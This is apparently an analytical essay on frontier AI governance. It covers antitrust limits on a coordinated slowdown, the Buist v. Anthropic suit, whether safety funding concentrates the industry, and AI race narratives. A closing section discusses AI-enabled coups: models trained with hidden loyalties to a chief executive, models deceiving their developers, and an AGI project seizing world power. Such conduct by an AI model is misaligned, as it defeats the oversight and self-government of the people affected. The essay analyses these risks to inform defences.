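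A law could also require each developer to report what it spent on compliance and how many days it waited for approval, which companies now keep to themselves. Independent researchers could then see whether these burdens fall more heavily on smaller companies. Large customers' contracts would show whether they demand audits from suppliers that the law exempts, which is how the GDPR seems to have helped Google. For open models, researchers could track whether large developers stop releasing weights when a law makes them responsible for what happens after release, and whether the small companies that used those weights switch to closed or Chinese models.

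## The antitrust dispute over a joint slowdown

Congress may take years to pass a law on frontier AI. In September, Amodei wrote that AI companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. But those companies are competitors, and American courts have long punished competitors who agree to hold back their products.

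### Why rivals can't simply agree to wait

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that a joint pause could fall into this category, because the companies would be promising one another not to develop or release products.

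Suppose two companies each plan to release a new model in March. If one decides by itself to wait until June, it breaks no antitrust law. If the other sees this and independently decides to wait, that is probably lawful too. But if they promise each other to wait, they have made an agreement, and customers who wanted the March models can sue.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a more careful kind of pause. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. Felstead thinks the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each one decides for itself under public pressure, the risk is small, but rivals may not follow. A formal contract between the companies to pause is the riskiest. They could instead sign separate contracts with the same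 auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

The companies therefore face a tradeoff, because firm promises, checks and penalties make a pause more likely to hold but also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. If companies used embedded evaluators to check that everyone was keeping to an agreed speed, that could also be evidence of an agreement. An evaluator who only checks a company's own safety practices doesn't create this problem.

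### The engineers' safety defence

The Supreme Court considered a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete for work on price. The society argued that price competition would push engineers to do cheap, inferior work that endangered the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so the society couldn't defend its ban by arguing that competition was bad in engineering. The Court added that exceptions for dangerous products and services would amount to repealing the Act.

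This makes a joint slowdown hard to defend even under the rule of reason. Companies could argue that a shared safety test helps competition, perhaps because hospitals would buy more AI if they trusted it. That argument is much harder to make for the slowdown itself, since its purpose is to relieve competitive pressure. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He sees this as the reason companies might agree to it, but a plaintiff's lawyer could quote the same words to show that the companies expected to be spared competition.

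Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies than with engineers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who had bought nothing from the companies. But a company's lawyers also have to consider what it would owe if it lost. Private plaintiffs can win three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to. If a court found that slower progress had cost each of 20 million subscribers $1 a month for a year, their losses would total $240 million and the companies would owe $720 million.

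### The waiver request and the replies

In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, Felstead reported. On 12 September, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, "or at least enable" them, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Officials wouldn't have to take part, he wrote, but they would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

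A waiver for conversations would let the companies discuss safety but not necessarily agree on a pace of development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the companies later approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad" exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown.

Altman endorsed pacing the day Amodei's essay appeared. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements, but added, "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

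Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, replied on 15 September, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," in remarks collected by Mondaq. In business slang, a moat is whatever protects a company from competitors. Ferguson objected to the combination. If the leading companies only agreed to slow down, a rival outside the agreement could overtake them. Regulation could prevent that by slowing the rival too, while an exemption would let the leaders plan their own speed together.

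Former Democratic officials were no keener on an exemption. Lina Khan wrote that existing laws could already deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, thought companies didn't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that genuine safety collaboration was already legal without an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in September, also thought existing law left enough room for such collaboration. He offered to meet any frontier company with a concern, and his department was considering new guidance.

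These replies cover joint safety work much better than a joint slowdown. None of the officials said that competitors could lawfully agree on how fast to improve their models. Khan's answer also works best for a defective product that harms its buyer. It helps less with Amodei's worry about agents taking over much of the internet, because the damage might be too large for any company to pay for by the time anyone sued.

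### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, in federal court in Northern California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, and that subscribers will get slower improvements for their money. They want to represent every individual in the United States who has bought a paid subscription to one of these services since 12 September, according to Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026).

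The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents or secret witnesses. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", Stan reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also argue that Amodei's waiver request shows the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows they went ahead anyway.

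The plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told reporters that it "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies control safety through private agreements. Besides triple damages, they want an order forbidding the companies to set joint limits on development speed, computing power, training, or release dates. Each company could still take its own safety measures. Such an order would still allow Anthropic's six-week delay of its next training run, as long as Anthropic had decided on it independently.

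The public statements are weaker evidence than the plaintiffs suggest. An executive who calls a rival's proposal a good idea hasn't promised to carry it out, and Amodei warned in his essay that some forms of coordination would need government support. Lehane's comment helps the plaintiffs more, because it describes work the companies had already done together. The plaintiffs would still have to show that this work included an agreement about speed. They would also have to prove a loss by estimating how much better the models would have been without the agreement, and their lawyers filed the complaint only six days into the period it covers.

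Arab48 reported that no court had ruled on the claims by 21 September. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), dated 8 November, still described the lawsuit as new.

### What could take the place of a waiver

Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to work together on safety than the argument over a waiver suggests. Many others in the field seem to agree. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether a joint slowdown needs special protection. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption, but most thought guidance from the agencies would help. One said industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. Another wanted guidance but wished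 for more confidence in the people now running the agencies.

The alternatives differ in how fully they answer Karpf's question of who should set the pace, and in how they would affect a company that took no part in the discussions.

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter stating whether the department would challenge it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Two developers might ask, for example, whether they may run the same weapons test on each other's models before release. A favourable letter means the department doesn't currently intend to challenge the plan, but customers and states can still sue. Courts may find the agencies' views persuasive, according to Mondaq.

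A letter doesn't bind anyone outside the plan, so a start-up could ignore the two developers' test and release its model. But it would have problems if large customers or Congress came to expect every developer to pass the test, which its two biggest rivals had designed. The department could reduce this risk by consulting smaller developers and developers of open models before replying, and by insisting that anyone may use the test.

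**Guidance modelled on the 2014 cybersecurity statement.** In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. They meant information such as the signatures of known attacks and ways to defend against them, not prices, output or business plans. Woodward mentioned this statement in September. Similar guidance for AI could cover a company that wants to warn its rivals about a way around its model's safeguards, or to report an escape by its agents.

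The 2014 approach wouldn't let the leading companies set the pace for themselves or anyone else, because it doesn't cover information such as release dates and training budgets. That should reassure critics, but it gives Amodei only the easier part of what he wants. Sharing could still hurt outsiders. If the four largest companies warned only one another about an attack, a small developer's model would stay vulnerable after they had fixed theirs. To prevent this, the agencies could require open membership.

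Guidance is also easy to change. One of the Chamber's contributors prefers it to a statute because officials can withdraw it when the technology changes. But a company deciding whether to hold back a model for a year might not want to rely on guidance that officials can withdraw. The agencies can also only explain the law or say how they will enforce it, and can't create an exemption that Congress hasn't passed.

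If the government convened the talks, an official could chair them, keep the discussion to safety, and record and publish what the companies agree. That would improve on private calls between chief executives, but it probably wouldn't protect the companies from a lawsuit, because the government would be encouraging an agreement without requiring one. The plaintiffs in *Buist* stress that no agency compelled the companies to do anything.

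Of the four alternatives, this one makes it easiest for the leading companies to set the pace for rivals who aren't included, since someone has to choose whom to invite. The White House invited the heads of giant companies to sign its September accord. If a similar group recommended a speed limit and officials adopted it, smaller developers would have to follow a rule they hadn't discussed. *China Daily*, a state newspaper with its own interest in the matter, called Amodei's plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", and an American start-up might agree. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" but still see a use for structured safety talks until Washington has better leadership.

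**Rules that bind every company.** Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If the law required developers to stop at a certain level of danger, a company that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its rivals. In a passage of the September essay quoted by The American Conservative, Amodei calls regulation the most effective way to slow down, and his November proposals rely mostly on it.

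If a statute governs the slowdown, officials set the pace, but antitrust law still lets leading developers lobby them together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), truckers sued a group of railways that had campaigned jointly for laws against heavy trucks. The Supreme Court ruled that the Sherman Act doesn't forbid competitors to lobby together, even for a law that would hurt their rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore run less legal risk by asking Congress to slow everyone down than by agreeing with each other to slow down.

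Whether a slowdown keeps the leading company ahead depends largely on what the law limits. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on a test of ability and improves by 10 points a year, while a newcomer's scores 95 and improves by 15. The newcomer catches up in a year. If a law limits both to 8 points a year, the newcomer stays 5 points behind while the law lasts. If the law instead forbids any model from scoring above 105 without better safeguards, the leader reaches the ceiling in six months and the newcomer reaches it two months later.

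Amodei has proposed both kinds of limit. The power to block models above a certain level of ability works like a ceiling, while the 60 to 90 day wait works more like a speed limit. The wait's effect on newcomers depends on which models count as significantly more capable. If officials compare each model with the same company's previous one, a newcomer would have to wait even when its rivals had used equally strong models for months. Officials could avoid this by comparing each new model with the strongest one that any company already uses for research.

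## Does the bet make its own scenario more likely?

A funder who bets on a few AI developers gives them money, staff and public standing, which could make it harder for anyone else to catch up. The bet could therefore make its own scenario more likely. Leverage weighting, which favours the scenarios where one's own effort would change the outcome most, usually ignores this effect. It multiplies the chance of each scenario by the good a person could do there, and treats the chance as fixed.

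### A worked example

The formula below adds the missing part. It is an illustration made up for this purpose, and so are its numbers. Let p be the chance of a concentrated world, in which few actors control the most advanced AI. The chance of a dispersed world, in which many do, is then 1 − p. Without the bet, the two worlds have values V_C and V_D, on a scale from 0 for the worst future to 1 for the best. The bet adds g_C to the value of the concentrated world and g_D to the value of the dispersed one. It also raises p by an amount δ. Its net value is:

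p·g_C + (1 − p)·g_D + δ·[(V_C + g_C) − (V_D + g_D)]

The first two terms are the gain that leverage weighting already counts. The last term is the shift in the odds multiplied by the difference in value between the two worlds.

Suppose p is 0.7, the concentrated world is worth 0.6 and the dispersed one 0.7, and the bet adds 0.02 to the concentrated world and nothing to the dispersed one. The ordinary gain is 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014. With the bet, the concentrated world is worth 0.62, which is 0.08 less than the dispersed one. The bet breaks even when δ is 0.014 ÷ 0.08 = 0.175, so it does more harm than good only if it raises the chance of concentration from 70 to above 87.5 per cent. Hardly any single grant could do that. But if the dispersed world is worth 0.9, the difference is 0.28 and the bet breaks even when δ is 0.05, a rise from 70 to 75 per cent.

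If the concentrated world is the better one, δ raises the bet's value instead of lowering it. With V_C at 0.7 and V_D at 0.6, a δ of 0.05 adds 0.006 to the bet, which is then worth 0.020. Someone who thinks that thousands of uncontrolled models would be a catastrophe has no reason to worry about δ and may want it to be large. Disagreements about whether safety money entrenches the leaders are therefore often disagreements about which world people would prefer.

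The effect is harder to see when many funders make the same bet. Suppose the dispersed world is worth 0.9 and each funder raises p by 0.01. One funder acting alone gains 0.014 and loses 0.0028, for a net gain. Twenty funders would pay for overlapping work, since the best researchers and evaluators get money first, so suppose that together they add 0.06 to the value of the concentrated world rather than twenty times 0.02. They raise p by 0.2. Their ordinary gain is 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.042, but they lose 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.048 from the shift in the odds. As a group they do slightly more harm than good, although each funder moved the odds by only one percentage point.

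Funders who bet on concentration can make it more likely and still forecast it correctly. Suppose concentration would have a 50 per cent chance if nobody bet on it, and the bets raise this to 70. A funder who forecasts 70 per cent is then correct and sees no sign of a problem. To notice the effect of the bets, she would have to ask how likely concentration would have been if funders like her had spread their money more widely.

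### Money, standing, law and the state

Nobody has measured δ for a real grant or law, but its most obvious source is money. A grant buys a developer computing time or lets it put off a deal with investors. Talent may matter more. Amodei's account of Anthropic's recruits suggests that a reputation for safety helps a company hire people who might otherwise have joined a smaller developer. Under his "race to the top", rivals copy the company's practices and its advantage shrinks, but only over companies that can afford to copy them.

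When a respected safety group joins a company's board or tests its models, it also gives the company legitimacy with regulators and customers. A start-up that the group has never worked with gets no such endorsement, even if it is just as careful.

Law can also help make the forecast come true. Officials who expect to supervise four companies will tend to choose legal duties that suit a market of that size. The history of privacy law and airline licences suggests that whether this keeps other companies out depends on the duties.

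Ties to the state are easier to document. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that governments have come to treat the largest AI companies as "not just too big, but too strategically important, to fail". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the defence suppliers Palantir and Scale AI both warned Washington about China and in the same years won contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively. Neither company is a safety organisation, so their contracts are weak evidence about the effects of safety strategies.

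American controls on chip exports are a better test. The Biden administration imposed broad controls in October 2022, and Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced the key work on them to several people who had overlapped at the White House science office and at CSET, a think tank. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave money to CSET and paid for a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

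So people and money from the safety world helped bring about export controls that concentrate advanced chips in some countries. The controls' effect on the number of developers is less clear. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer that Chinese developers are competing on efficiency and adoption, partly because of these constraints. The controls may have encouraged cheap open-weight models, which spread AI more widely. Closeness to the state can also hurt a developer, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

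### Belief in a race

A belief can raise δ even if nobody funds the leading companies. If officials think the United States is racing China to build AGI, they have a reason to favour the companies in front, relax competition law for them, or merge them into a single project.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, separated the risks of a real race from the risks of talking about one. Either a race or talk of one could make conflict more likely and lead developers to cut corners on safety and governance. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to describe AI development in ways that encouraged collaboration.

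Ó hÉigeartaigh has since made a stronger claim. In a later paper, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he says the story of a contest between America and China for world dominance began as "a fiction" and in important respects remains one. He argues that a race needs at least two participants, and he finds the strong version of the story almost only in the West. He thinks the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies, and that many of the people who warn about China stand to gain from the warnings through investments or looser rules.

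He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue in The Wire China that most of Beijing's influential advisers see today's methods as a promising but probably inadequate step towards AGI, that the leadership has not made AGI a national target, and that there is no sign of a Manhattan-style programme. Chinese plans concentrate on getting ordinary firms to use AI. Transformer adds that AI+, the most detailed national plan, doesn't mention AGI, and that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state effort to build AGI would need. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

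This is good evidence about China's public plans, but a secret programme might leave few traces in it. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and China's latest five-year plan cautiously mentions exploring development paths for general AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mostly agree with Ó hÉigeartaigh but limit the claim to how China talks and behaves in public. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) thinks both races are real, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers.

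The belief that the US and China are in an AI race can come true even if it starts out false. If American officials merge or subsidise their companies to beat China, Chinese officials have a reason to do the same, and racing becomes policy in both countries. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if this belief takes hold. Transformer reports a small example from 2025, when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai at the time, and a Chinese participant there said that the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

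Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for racing also count against it. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and states care above all about survival, the United States would have a motive to get there first, but every rival would have a motive to stop it. The hurry would also make it easier to lose control of the system or to undermine democracy at home. But a mathematical model from RAND, an American research organisation, weighs the benefits of being first against dangers such as uncontrolled AI and war, and suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration. If RAND is right, better-informed officials would still race, and correcting the story about China would lower δ by less than Ó hÉigeartaigh hopes.

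American politicians cite the AI race as a reason to move fast and regulate less. In material collected by Lawfare, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and Senator Ted Cruz says that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it without European-style regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which officials and companies cite national security to limit rules at home and to reduce international efforts to statements of principle. In 2024 a website paid for by Andreessen Horowitz warned that California's SB 1047 would let China take the lead.

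The story doesn't necessarily concentrate the industry. Most start-ups also want light regulation, and a venture capital firm that backs them paid for the website. The story has also supported opposite policies on chips. Under President Biden, officials used it to justify keeping chips out of China. Under President Trump, officials describe victory as a world that runs on American technology, and Rendall and colleagues cite the permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China as a sign that Washington isn't consistently racing. The belief seems most likely to raise δ when it leads to a single project, state contracts or an exemption from competition law.

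People who work on AI safety didn't start the belief in an AI race, but they have helped to spread it. Aschenbrenner's essays are the obvious example. In 2024 Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which allied democracies would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. In November 2026 he still gave the need to stop authoritarian states from building AI first as a reason against a pause. But Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors as early as 2018, when he argued against limits on facial recognition. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismisses the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction, yet the administration he works for still talks of a race. Much of the belief would therefore exist without any safety movement. Amodei also wants to co-operate with China on safety, and in his essay he praises the White House for arranging a hotline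 with Beijing for AI incidents.

### The test case

People worried about the dangers of AI helped found OpenAI and Anthropic, and others with the same worries funded some of their early work. If safety strategies create the concentration they plan for, there should be evidence of it in the history of these two companies.

OpenAI was founded in 2015 to prevent concentration of power, with a mission to build safe AI and spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee safety and governance work, and he planned to visit roughly once a week. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) says the case for the grant rested more on this partnership than on the money.

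The foundation made a few-actor bet. It wanted to become closely involved with one of the "small number" of industry groups that were explicitly trying to build transformative AI, advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. It thought that only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It also used leverage weighting, which means it weighted scenarios by how much its work would matter in them. It believed its work on AI would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years or sooner, and that in that case OpenAI was fairly likely to be "an extraordinarily important organization", with far more influence than groups that only worked on reducing risk.

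Open Philanthropy didn't share OpenAI's original enthusiasm for spreading AI widely. It thought that doing so might reduce the risks, but might increase them if developers had to keep major breakthroughs secure. By the time of the grant, OpenAI had published material closer to the second view, and the foundation was no longer aware of any clear disagreement. This change came before the grant, so the grant can't have caused it, although people at the two organisations already knew one another. Still, the foundation chose a partner that was moving away from wide distribution, and the partnership let it raise its own doubts about wide distribution on the board.

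The money itself probably did little. The $30 million grant was about a quarter of one per cent of what Microsoft later put into OpenAI. Someone on the funder's side, who reviewed the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky, thought OpenAI would realistically have started without the grant. This person thought that OpenAI would then most likely have raised its next round and created its for-profit company somewhat earlier than 2019, so the grant might even have slowed things down. A critic replied that frontier research depends partly on luck, so early money buys more attempts at an impressive result, which attracts the next billion. But a company with promising researchers can often raise money before it has such a result, and OpenAI had other backers.

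The effect on OpenAI's standing is harder to dismiss. Open Philanthropy expected its partnership to raise the profile and legitimacy of safety work and to improve career options for people who wanted to do it. Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI gained legitimacy too. If it didn't need the money, he reasoned, it must have wanted something else, most obviously recognition as a safety venture. By his count, the grant was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. Anyone who used grant size as a guide to what safety experts valued would have concluded that a company building advanced AI mattered more than every group studying its dangers. Open Philanthropy answered that the size reflected OpenAI's importance to the whole field, which is the same assumption the bet rests on.

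Little is public about what Karnofsky's board seat achieved. He reportedly kept safety and governance on the agenda and pressed the other leaders to spend time on them. According to one second-hand account, the partnership led to real improvements that confidentiality agreements keep private. The foundation disclosed its ties to OpenAI at the outset. Its technical advisers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano both worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Four years after the grant, the Amodeis were running Anthropic, and Karnofsky joined its staff in 2025.

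Anthropic complicates the claim that safety money narrows the field. Its founders left OpenAI because the pace of progress alarmed them, and they started another frontier developer. Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI, started xAI. Open Philanthropy could name two suitable developers in 2017. People now usually list at least five at or near the frontier, and three of those go back to the group that started OpenAI. Without them, Google might have faced much less competition. By a simple count of companies, δ was negative. Amodei's argument for founding Anthropic also didn't depend on there being few developers. He writes that how a company builds AI matters enormously in a world where "a sizable number of actors" can build it.

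But the new developers compete with one another. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the real race is between American companies, two of the leading competitors were founded out of concern for safety. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. Nobody can say how fast AI would have advanced without OpenAI and Anthropic. Google was spending heavily on the same kind of research, and someone else might have released a popular chatbot a year or two later. That delay would still matter, since Amodei now thinks an extra year or two for safety work would greatly reduce the danger.

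To cover this, the formula needs another term, h, for the value that both worlds lose because faster progress leaves people less time to prepare. The net value of the bet falls by h. In the example where the dispersed world is worth 0.9, a bet that lowers the chance of concentration by 0.05 is worth 0.014 + 0.014 = 0.028, twice the ordinary gain. If it also speeds up progress enough to lower the value of each world by 0.03, it does more harm than good. The strongest criticism of the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore about speed, not monopoly.

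Concentration is clearest in talent. The researchers, the safety advocates and eventually the leading funder's own founder moved to a few companies. These are individual cases, not a head count, but Anthropic's recruiting follows the same pattern. The moves can produce good safety research that the companies can use at once. But those people are then not working for regulators, universities or smaller developers, which lowers the gains available if AI development is widely dispersed. A later funder looking for safety experts will find them at the leading companies and correctly conclude that she has the most leverage there.

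### Ways to lower the effect

The most direct remedy is to do work that helps in both worlds. In the first example, a project that adds 0.014 to the value of either world is worth as much as the bet that adds 0.02 to the concentrated one, without giving anyone a reason to want concentration. Forethought suggests two candidates. One is a reliable way to show that an AI system has no secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. The other is research that makes strong security cheaper, which would help five companies protect their models as much as it would help one.

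Publishing safety methods does the same, and can work across borders. Rendall and colleagues compare it to the United States telling the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state gains if its rival loses control of an AI system. However, some methods also make models more reliable and so easier to sell, and a company that publishes a method will usually have benefited from it first.

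Lawmakers can put an expiry date on any rule that limits who may build AI, so that it lapses unless renewed. A training run of 10^26 operations that costs about $140 million today might cost about $52 million in three years if computing prices keep falling at their recent rate. Lawmakers voting on renewal at that point would have to look at which companies the rule now covered and how many newcomers had arrived since it passed. But the leading companies can afford to lobby at every renewal, and a deadlocked Congress could let a necessary protection lapse. It would be sensible to let permission requirements and exemptions from competition law lapse by default, while keeping duties to report incidents, which do much less to keep anyone out.

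Public computing would address the money route. A government could lend computing time to universities and small developers if they meet the same safety standards as everyone else. At the prices above, $140 million would pay for about ten training runs of 10^25 operations, but not for the staff and experiments behind them. Researchers could also use the time to study safety on strong models without working for the company that made them. But if the government rents the chips from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, it will pay the companies that already own most of the hardware. A funder who thinks the concentrated world is safer will also see the programme as a mistake.

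Researchers at Forethought don't think that a single AI project is inevitable, and they propose two ways to limit the leader's advantage. The government could require the leading developer to sell cheap access to models close to its best. It could also require the developer to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best one. Effective computation accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips. If the leader tripled it every year, rivals would never be more than about two years behind. Buyers would have to protect the weights, so selling to a few well-secured rivals would work better than selling to anyone who asks.

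Funders can lower δ by having no stake in the companies. A foundation that holds shares in a developer, or whose director sits on its board, will find it harder to conclude that its money would do more good elsewhere. METR's donor list shows that safety work can attract large charities with no obvious interest in which company wins. Complete separation is difficult because most people who know enough about frontier AI to judge a grant have friends at the companies. A foundation can at least keep people with such ties out of decisions about which developers to support. It can also review afterwards whether its support helped make a developer one of the leaders or brought transformative AI closer. Open Philanthropy didn't list that question when it planned yearly reviews of its partnership with OpenAI. It planned to ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was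 still one of the few leading groups, and how far the two still agreed.

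## Power in a few hands against dangerous AI in many hands

People who disagree about whether AI is more dangerous in a few hands or in many usually have different disasters in mind. Some fear that a few people will use the strongest AI to rule everyone else, while others fear that AI able to cause a catastrophe will reach thousands of people, one of whom will be careless or violent.

### How a few people could seize a country

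Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the danger of power in a few hands in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Davidson explained their argument on Filan's podcast, in the episode *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025). He began with coups that don't involve AI. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, he said a military coup succeeds when soldiers expect it to. Nobody wants to be on the losing side, so the plotters capture a radio station and announce that they have already won. A tenth of the army can be enough if the other soldiers don't know that most of their comrades still back the old government.

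After a coup, the new rulers need everyone else to keep working. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which discontent was so widespread that the soldiers handed power back. Sufficiently capable AI could replace the officials and workers who refused to cooperate, so the rulers would no longer have to win them over.

For established democracies, Davidson worries more about "executive coups", in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on his power, as happened in Venezuela. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution, so a president who tried this would get little help from them. If robots replaced the soldiers, current law might allow the robots to be programmed to obey the president.

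Hidden loyalties would let someone do this in secret. A company could train a model that seems to serve its users but is loyal to the chief executive, then sell it to the army. Davidson thinks the plot could work even if only 10 per cent of military AI systems had the loyalty, as long as the other 90 per cent were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. But this would be harder for a company than for a president, who can claim a legal right to the systems' obedience and doesn't need to hide their loyalty. A researcher with a better test might discover the loyalty five years later in a stored copy of the company's model. The plotters would also need to control many of the hundreds of different AI systems that an army would use in its weapons.

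Filan suggested that a company able to build such a model should be afraid of it, because the model might be deceiving the company too. Davidson thought the company could still trust the model if it passed difficult tests that nobody had trained it to pass. But he agreed that a plotter who worried about this might hesitate to rush the model into the army.

The third mechanism is exclusive access to the strongest models, which would give whoever has it a large advantage over political opponents. AI companies have this access by default from the time they finish a model until they release it. A law that blocked dangerous releases but ignored internal use would lengthen that period, which is a good reason for Amodei's November proposals to cover both.

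Davidson thinks that having two companies instead of one would remove much of the risk. Each could check the other's models for hidden loyalties, and one company's system could control a military robot while the other's could shut it down. If each system had a 10 per cent chance of a hidden loyalty, and the chances were independent, both would have one only 1 per cent of the time, and they would also have to be loyal to the same person to act together. The protection disappears if the two companies collude. This adds to his case against a single project, though he thinks a very carefully designed one could be safer than today's lightly regulated companies.

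Filan also worried that AI systems that always enforce the law could make countries too stable. The United States, for example, exists because some British subjects broke British law. Davidson admitted that even a sensible version of his proposal might prevent too much change. People who automate an army will also have to decide, perhaps without realising it, which side it would take if California declared independence.

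### The first developer as a world government

Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could end up ruling the world without planning to. It assumes that people can make AI do what they intend, and that AI starts improving itself very quickly. The project's governing board would decide whom its AGI obeys. The AGI would soon lead to superintelligence, which might let the project raise an army very rapidly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The project could then share its power, for example by publishing the model, but nobody could force it to.

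Forethought thinks this is least likely to happen to a private company, because its government has far more force and could take it over. Other countries could restrain a government project by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment. A coalition of governments that controlled the whole chip supply chain would be the hardest to stop.

Forethought nevertheless prefers a coalition of democracies, because the other members could resist if one became more authoritarian. It proposes temporary rules, like those of the satellite organisation Intelsat, because people would write better ones later with AI's help. Countries would have fixed, weighted votes, so that none could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and guarantees of their sovereignty, to give them less reason to steal the model or bomb the project.

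The author calls these recommendations "weakly held", doesn't plan to pursue the research and gives no probability. The lead would also have to grow very quickly. American developers are only months apart, and a rival three months behind would still have time to respond unless AI did many years of ordinary research in those months.

Even a well-meaning project would leave everyone else dependent on its goodwill. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. Leaders who no longer need customers, voters or allies also lose some of their reasons to behave well, and their positions attract people who want power for its own sake.

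### When one careless or hostile actor is enough

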